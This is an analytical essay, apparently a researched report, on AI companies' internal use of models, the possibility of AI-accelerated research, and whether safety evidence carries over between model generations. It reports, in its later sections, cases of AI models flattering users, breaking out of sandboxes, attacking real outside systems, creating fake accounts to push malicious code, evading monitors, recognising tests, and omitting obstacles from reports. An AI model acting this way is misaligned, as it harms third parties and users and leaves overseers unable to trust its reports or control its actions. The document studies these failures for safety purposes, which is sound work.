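*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI, warned that AI companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use was largely ungoverned. New laws have since partly filled that gap.

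California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must publish a report on a specific model only when they make that model available to others.

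Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. But they submit the main safety report on a model to the EU's AI Office, not the public, and it is due when they place the model on the European market. They may never have to submit one for a model they use only for their own research.

Under both sets of rules, officials can learn something about a company's general approach to internal risk, and in California they can also learn about the company's own assessments of that risk. Neither set of rules requires the company to tell the public how far its best internal model is ahead of its best released one, which outsiders would need to know to judge the size of the next step.

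## What happens to the steps when AI systems do the research?

Staff at an AI company use each new internal model, so they have some idea how large each step is even when outsiders don't. They could lose that knowledge if AI systems design, train and test their own successors. The same small steps may arrive faster, and people may check the successive models less often, so that more changes between one human check and the next.

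### Faster steps and fewer human checks

Suppose a company takes a month to examine each new model, and AI agents cut the time needed to build one from two months to two weeks. Each model is still only slightly better than its predecessor, but by the time the staff finish examining one, two newer models exist. The company can fix this by examining models faster or by delaying the next model.

Suppose the staff still get a new model every two months, but the agents train four other models in between and use each to help build the next. The staff then face a step five times as large, and they have never used those four models. Examining the latest model faster won't help much. Somebody has to examine the intermediate models too, or at least keep copies so that people can later trace where the behavior changed.

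Fewer checks also let flaws build up. In the earlier example, the 100th system was sound 98 percent of the time when people repaired half of the inherited flaws at every step. If people check only every tenth system but repair flaws just as well when they do, that figure falls to about 83 percent.

### When research feeds on itself

The idea of a machine that designs better machines is old. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that it would cause an "explosion", with only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. Shah and colleagues consider accelerating growth plausible enough to plan for. They use a standard economic model of research, which Ege Erdil and colleagues had applied to software in 2024:

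(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−*β*</sup>*I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency. The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is software efficiency, or how much useful work AI software gets out of each unit of computing power.
- *t* is time.
- *I* is the input to research, such as the number of researchers.
- *λ* is the return to adding more input. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
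- *β* measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.
- *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*, better software amounts to more researchers, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *θc*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *γ* = *λ* − *β* + 1.

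The proportional growth rate is therefore *θc*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>. Economists call the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* the returns to research. When *r* is above 1, *γ* is also above 1, and growth accelerates without limit because each improvement adds more research labor than the next one requires. When *r* is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a steady pace, and when *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

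Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>*β* − *λ*</sup> times as long, or 2<sup>1 − *r*</sup> times as long when *β* = 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months, slightly less than the eight months Shah and colleagues cite for language models up to 2023.

| Returns to research (*r*) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
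|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.83 | 6 months | 9.6 months | 17 months | 9 years |

At *r* = 1.2, all the doublings after the tenth would take less than one more year combined. The model must break down before that year ends, but a developer could lose control of its checks much sooner.

The earlier calculation with step size, margin and detection lag shows how. Ruan and colleagues found that each doubling of training computation adds about the same amount to a model's underlying capability. If a doubling of software efficiency does the same, capability grows faster as the doublings get shorter. Suppose capability initially grows by 1 unit a month, a pace at which every failure in the earlier example was correctable. At *r* = 1.2, the pace passes 1.7 units a month during the fifth doubling,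 when the risk of an uncorrectable failure begins. By the tenth doubling it is about 3.5 units a month, and any failure would be uncorrectable. At *r* = 0.83, the pace falls to about a third of a unit a month by the tenth doubling, and the checks get easier.

### Estimates of *r* and the need for computing power

The figure of 0.83 comes from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues had the best data. Its standard error is 0.15, so a 95 percent interval, from about 0.54 to 1.12, includes 1. Shah and colleagues report a median estimate above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. None of these fields closely resembles work on today's largest models.

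The model also treats ideas as the product of thinking alone, but researchers must run experiments, which need computing power. Erdil, who expects bottlenecks to limit an AI-driven acceleration, raised this point with the same colleagues who produced the estimates. Leaving out experiments makes the model's growth too fast. On the other hand, the model holds computing power fixed, which makes its growth too slow, because companies keep buying more.

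If *r* is below 1, software progress can't run away on a fixed stock of chips, but it won't necessarily slow down while data centers are still growing. When computing power grows at a steady rate, software efficiency in the model eventually grows *r*/(1 − *r*) times as fast. At *r* = 0.83, that is almost five times as fast, so if computing power doubled every two years, software efficiency would eventually double about every five months.

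Shah and colleagues also cite a 2023 model by Davidson that accounts for rising research spending. Its median forecast was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human cognitive work to being able to do nearly all of it. Effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would grow about 10,000-fold in that time. At the recent rates Shah and colleagues cite for training computation and software, the same growth would take just under four years, so the forecast is on average only moderately faster than the existing trend.

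Research labor may be a poor substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labor, each set to 1 at today's level. The constant *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other, with more negative values making replacement harder. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with *ρ* = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. With the equal weights used here, the limit is (½)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. The table holds computing power fixed.

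| Research labor multiplied by | Speedup if *ρ* = −0.1 | Speedup if *ρ* = −0.2 | Speedup if *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The three columns differ little in the first row but widely in the last. A company that has increased its research labor tenfold could hardly tell from its own progress which column applies to it, so even if it sees no bottleneck now, it can't infer much about how far the acceleration could go.

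Even if skeptics are right that a strong bottleneck will prevent an unlimited explosion, developers could still run out of time to examine each system before the next one arrives. At the lowest limit in the table, a company that now releases a model every ten weeks would take the same step in 12 days.

Direct estimates have not settled how well labor can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline analysis, labor and computing power could replace each other fairly easily. When the analysis accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

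*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and labor the other third. This cuts the effective returns to research about threefold, to below 1. The post proposes measuring the missing quantities directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This is sensible because the historical data can't separate the effects of inputs that grew together.

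Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. But many software innovations help only in very large models, which makes an explosion less likely. Epoch AI does not say which effect is larger, and it calls the evidence for a computing bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

### How much of the research AI does now

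Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

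Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result. For each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they measure how quickly Claude improved at this task, not how much faster real training has become.

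The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A company that let Claude choose every step would therefore lose many good human decisions as well as bad ones.

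Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

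The underlying change may have been more gradual than the rise from 1 to 26 percent. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead a large group of them, much as all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. The ratings also depend on how Claude judges its own role. Still, generous grading alone could not have produced such a figure if people had largely run the company by hand.

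OpenAI published its own measurements the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The total running time of agents in its research organization was below total human working time until June, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI measured working time, and an agent can work for a day without producing anything useful.

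Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Those interventions slow the research, but each one also gives a person a look at what the agent is doing. As agents improve, interventions become rarer and people see less of the work. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex tasks. That is good for productivity, but the company then needs another way to notice when an agent goes wrong.

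### From faster work to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. According to a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the same limit would apply to code output if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. So an eightfold rise in code must partly reflect a change in what people use code for, such as testing ideas they would once have dropped.

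Staff surveys don't settle how much AI increases researchers' output. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its size, its wording and the difficulty people generally have judging their own productivity.

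Anthropic and its critics also disagreed about how much a given productivity gain would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed, to double overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, expresses doubt that staff had become four times as productive, but offers a guess that a fivefold acceleration of their labor would be enough to double progress.

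METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. This fits the lower requirement better, since nobody suggests that the company's staff had become 40 times as productive. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose 1.9-fold, AI's share would be a speedup of about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the rise. Lorica notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

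This is the best available evidence that automation has begun to compress the steps, but it covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. It also can't show whether *r* is above 1. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to know how much of the speedup came from better AI and how much from more chips, and how quickly new ideas were getting harder to find.

### Anthropic's scenarios and the danger of compounding

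Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, because good research judgment doesn't come from larger models or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading there. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power and how efficiently they use it.

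Small-step testing would be easiest if progress stalled, since developers could catch up on checks they had missed. If people continue to choose directions and judge results, the method depends on how much work each person must judge. If AI systems build their successors, people may have to rely on evidence those systems produced.

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as each model builds the next. Failures could become more frequent but less well understood until people lose control. The company also thinks developers may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether this is happening. It says a better outcome is also possible, in which models are aligned and capable enough to solve the problem or wise enough to stop.

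Nobody has measured compounding across many generations of real models, but like any series of slight deteriorations, it could be easy to miss. Suppose one action in 1,000 is misaligned in the first model, and the rate rises by a fifth with each generation. Detecting the first rise reliably would take about 430,000 tests of each of the first two models. After ten generations, the rate would be about six times the original, and 2,000 tests each of the first and latest models would usually be enough to detect the increase. If the rise continued, about a quarter of actions would be misaligned after 30 generations. A company would have almost two years to make the easier comparison if generations were ten weeks apart, but only ten weeks if they were one week apart.

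### Does safety work accelerate too?

Shah and colleagues reply that AI will also do the safety work. A change that is sudden in calendar time would then look more gradual relative to the human and AI labor spent preparing for it. They eventually expect AI to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires. This plan is reasonable and probably necessary, since human researchers alone could not keep up with a much faster chain of successor systems.

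Anthropic has some evidence that having AI systems do the research can work. In an experiment it published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on a version of the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues studied. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

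The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were, because they probably used about ten times as many working hours as the two people. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So the agents sped up research on a safety problem with a good automatic score, but they did not show that the solution would work on the systems that matter. Much capability research also has a good automatic score, because a developer can measure whether training got faster or a benchmark result went up. If automation favors work that computers can score, capability research may speed up more than safety research.

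OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume progress in safety would match progress in capability, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In the essay that Kahn describes, Pachocki reported that written reasoning was becoming less reliable as a record of what a model is doing. More AI labor can help people read more of those records, but it can't recover what a model never wrote down.

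Even if safety labor speeds up as much as research does, some of the detection lag may not shrink. Suppose the three-month lag in the earlier example consists of two months of labor, such as reproducing a failure and designing a fix, and one month of waiting for the failure to appear. Capability again grows initially at 1 unit a month, with a step of 5 and a margin of 10, and AI then speeds up research and safety labor by the same factor.

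| Speedup | Detection lag | Growth during the lag | Chance of an uncorrectable failure | The same chance if safety labor does not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.7 months | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 1.4 months | 7 | 40% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.25 months | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Automated safety work raises the speedup that the developer can tolerate without risk from about 1.7 to 3. Beyond that, the month of waiting uses up the margin, so adding more AI safety researchers makes no difference. If the wait were only a week and labor made up the rest of the three months, the developer could tolerate a ninefold speedup. A company that plans to automate its research should therefore identify which parts of its checks are waiting time and shorten those first.

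### Checks that labor can and cannot speed up

AI systems can speed up any check that mainly takes reading, writing or computing. Agents can write new tests, search transcripts for odd behavior, attack a safeguard and try to reproduce a reported failure. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer can also read code as fast as other agents write it.

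Large-scale use also shortens the wait for rare failures. Anthropic's agents were making a billion decisions a month in August 2026, and at that rate a failure that occurs once in a million decisions would happen about every 45 minutes. But running more copies does not shorten the wait for a failure that appears only after one agent has worked on the same project for three months. Testers can give a model an invented three-month history, which may reveal some of these failures early, but they won't know whether it reveals the right ones until some agents have actually worked that long.

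Harms outside the company can take even longer to appear. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what decades of taking a drug will do to people, or bring an election forward. Similarly, a short experiment can test only parts of a claim that a model won't gradually make its users worse at spotting errors, because the claim is about habits that people form over months.

Real users are also hard to replace. Simulated users and replayed conversations reflect how people used earlier models, while customers and criminals keep finding new uses for stronger ones. If models arrive every two weeks, people have only two weeks to discover what each one can do. The company then has less evidence for forecasting the next model's behavior, at a time when it needs more.

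Some checks need human judgment because they depend on what people are willing to accept. An AI system can estimate how likely a model is to leak private data, but the company and the public have to decide whether that risk is worth taking. People may also have to judge whether a model's alignment research is sound, especially if they don't yet trust the model. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

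Human judgment is slow, so companies have a strong reason to automate it. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Handing more of the review to Claude speeds up the research but removes a check that comes from outside the chain. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. That limit would give the slow checks time to finish, provided that companies stop when they lose confidence.

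## Do the lessons from one model carry over to the next?

A company's confidence in a new model comes partly from its experience with older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes this in a formal argument, claiming that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also cites other evidence, including tests of the current models, and lists as a limitation that the relevant tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far this kind of argument can be trusted.

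### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and expected the change to be fairly subtle. Instead the model became *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

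OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in tests of the model's behavior and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favorable results and later called that the wrong decision.

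The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's findings about each change therefore did not hold for the combination, even though this was only a new version of the same model. The step in capability was probably tiny, but OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

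OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a launch, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. These changes should help with later models, but they are not evidence that the next model was less sycophantic. Restoring the old version showed only that OpenAI could undo the mistake. A sycophancy test also won't catch other problems, and the broader lesson, that people may prefer a model that is bad for them, is much harder to turn into a test.

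### Models that acted on real systems during tests

In 2026, models from several companies acted against real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pachocki wrote that the agents did not try to manipulate people, but crossed other boundaries in ways that went against values they had learned in other settings. Their training had carried over only partly to the new situation.

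Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, each with a different Claude model. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models then got into real third parties' systems. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic's audits before release had found milder failures of the same kind but gave no sign of anything this severe. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials. This partly supports Barak's view that developers will see smaller failures before larger ones. But the smaller failures did not show how serious the next ones would be, or in which situations to expect them.

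The models also went wrong for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated its access as permitted. When researchers replayed the episode, it acted against the company in 69 percent of runs, and more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and a forceful note from the user cut it to zero. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Clearer signs that it was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that had studied only Opus 4.7 would have learned to state explicitly what is off limits, but not that a later model might explain away evidence that its environment is real.

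A separate incident took place in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

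Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. A developer therefore can't check a claim about what a model will do by asking the model what would be harmful.

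### How long detection took

The earlier calculation assumed a detection lag of three months. The actual lags in these cases ran from three days to seven months.

People noticed the sycophancy quickly because so many of them were talking to the model. A single action by a single agent is much easier to miss. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but a more harmful action of the same kind could have gone unnoticed just as long.

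Anthropic took longest to find the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 test runs, missed the incident. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. They then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

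By August, Anthropic had released at least four newer models. All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had noticed the first incident in January, it could have closed the connection before the later models took those tests.

Understanding a failure takes time too. On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By early September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. A company that had trained a successor in August based on the first explanation would have secured its test environments without addressing the bias.

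### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The clearest improvement between recent models came in tests that put a model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

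Anthropic now runs a test called Siren on its new models before deployment. The test gives a model a routine task and leaves something that would help with it outside the sandbox (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave much less once they are there. They have improved more at leaving alone what they find outside the sandbox than at staying inside it.

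Starting from Mythos 5 also makes later models look better, because it behaved unusually badly. Anthropic built two tests based on the summer's incidents. In both, an AI auditor simulates the model's surroundings and tries to draw out bad behavior. One test gives the model a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going out of bounds. The other gives it ordinary programming work that it can't finish without breaking out of its sandbox.

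| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The escape column shows fairly steady improvement, except for a setback with Mythos 5. The hacking column shows no such trend. On the hacking test, Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.7, which is several months older. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the escape test but did severe harm in a third of runs in the hacking test, so even for a single model, a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on a closely related test. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order of the models, since the results depend on how the auditor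 works.

Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions, only one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on safety tests, but the decline was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. This is an actual case of a slight deterioration between closely related models getting past safety tests.

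A successor's better behavior also has to be weighed against its greater ability. AISI asked models to try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. In the weakest sandbox, though, 45 percent of the attempts it made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Anthropic could correctly say that Mythos 5.2 is much less inclined to leave a sandbox than Mythos 5, but not that the sandbox now holds the model better.

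### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credited methods OpenAI had long been developing. The latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November 2026 and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

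The second result may matter more to a developer that relies on what it can observe, so adding these results up and calling the model slightly better could be misleading. An agent that takes an improper action often leaves a trace, but if it works around a missing file without saying so, its user may never learn that its work is unsound. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions help people who work in Codex but don't change the model's own tendency.

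Anthropic had a similar result in September. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the tests based on the incidents, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when an operator told it to assert something it knew to be false.

Developers should therefore make a separate prediction for each kind of failure, as they should for each dangerous skill, and expect some of the predictions to be wrong.

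### Tests that the model recognizes

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on the institute's pre-deployment testing of recent models. In 96 percent of cases in one test, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

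A little arithmetic shows why this matters for comparing one model with the next. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognizes, *r* its failure rate in those, and *q* its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. The tests then measure

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Suppose that two successive models both fail 5 percent of the time when they don't recognize a test (*q* = 5 percent) and never fail a test they recognize. If the first model recognizes half the tests and the second recognizes 96 percent, the measured failure rate falls from 2.5 percent to 0.2 percent. The successor looks more than twelve times as safe but would fail just as often in use.

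The bias can also make the successor look worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did severe harm only in runs where they said that the environment was fake. If *r* is 10 percent and *q* is still 5 percent, the same rise in awareness raises the measured rate from 7.5 to 9.8 percent. Anthropic concedes that the models were right that the exercise was a simulation. But in the real incidents Mythos 5 also dismissed the actual internet as fake, so Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers count bad behavior as evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

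Developers can't measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so anyone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. But when the testers asked afterward, the share of tests that the model identified rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent.

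The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that it makes little difference whether a reasoning model says it is in a test. But Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing such thoughts in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Work by Nayan and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. They found that a model can be good at spotting tests without acting on what it notices, and that control over this is a separate skill. If so, a developer has to measure the effect again for each new model.

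At Anthropic, investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity and score how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without that estimate.

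Still, given these figures, awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in the weakened sandbox. Even if Mythos 5 had no awareness, and awareness prevented every failure by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of scenarios, the rate would have fallen only from 39 to about 22 percent. It actually fell to 3.1 percent. The 43 percent comes from different tests, and the awareness could have been concentrated in the scenarios where the model would otherwise have misbehaved. But it would have to be very concentrated to explain the whole drop, so Anthropic's training probably changed something else as well.

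Newer Claude models did better in reruns of the July incident, possibly because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree on how much credit to give each explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work would help to settle the question. Such tests are hard to build, and the summer's incidents have made it harder to justify running them on the live internet.

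### Training away the failures that people can see

Companies train new models partly on the failures they noticed in old ones. This can teach a model to stop misbehaving, or only to stop misbehaving in ways that people notice, and these two outcomes look the same at first.

Suppose a model fails 100 times in a month and its monitors catch 80 of the failures. The developer trains the next model on those 80. The training removes 76 of them but none of the 20 that the monitors missed.

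| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that monitors catch | 80 | 4 |
| Failures that monitors miss | 20 | 20 |
| All failures | 100 | 24 |
| Share that monitors catch | 80% | 17% |

The model has improved by 76 percent, but the developer sees a 95 percent improvement. Nobody has changed the monitors, yet they now catch only one in six failures, down from four in five, so the developer starts the next step knowing less about what is going wrong. This happens without the model intending to hide anything.

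Training can make matters worse if it rewards a model for behaving well only under supervision. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behavior that depends on oversight. On one benchmark, the model built for these experiments mentioned that it might be in a test in at most 1 percent of episodes, compared with 6 to 23 percent for ordinary versions. When the researchers asked it directly, it was more likely to suspect a test if it had been told that a monitor was watching. Because the researchers made this model to have the problem, the results show that the problem can arise, but not how common it is in commercial models.

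Pachocki describes how this could arise in ordinary training. A developer can start with a model whose thoughts seem aligned and then train it to achieve very hard goals. Under enough pressure, the model may learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal, though its reasoning would still read well.

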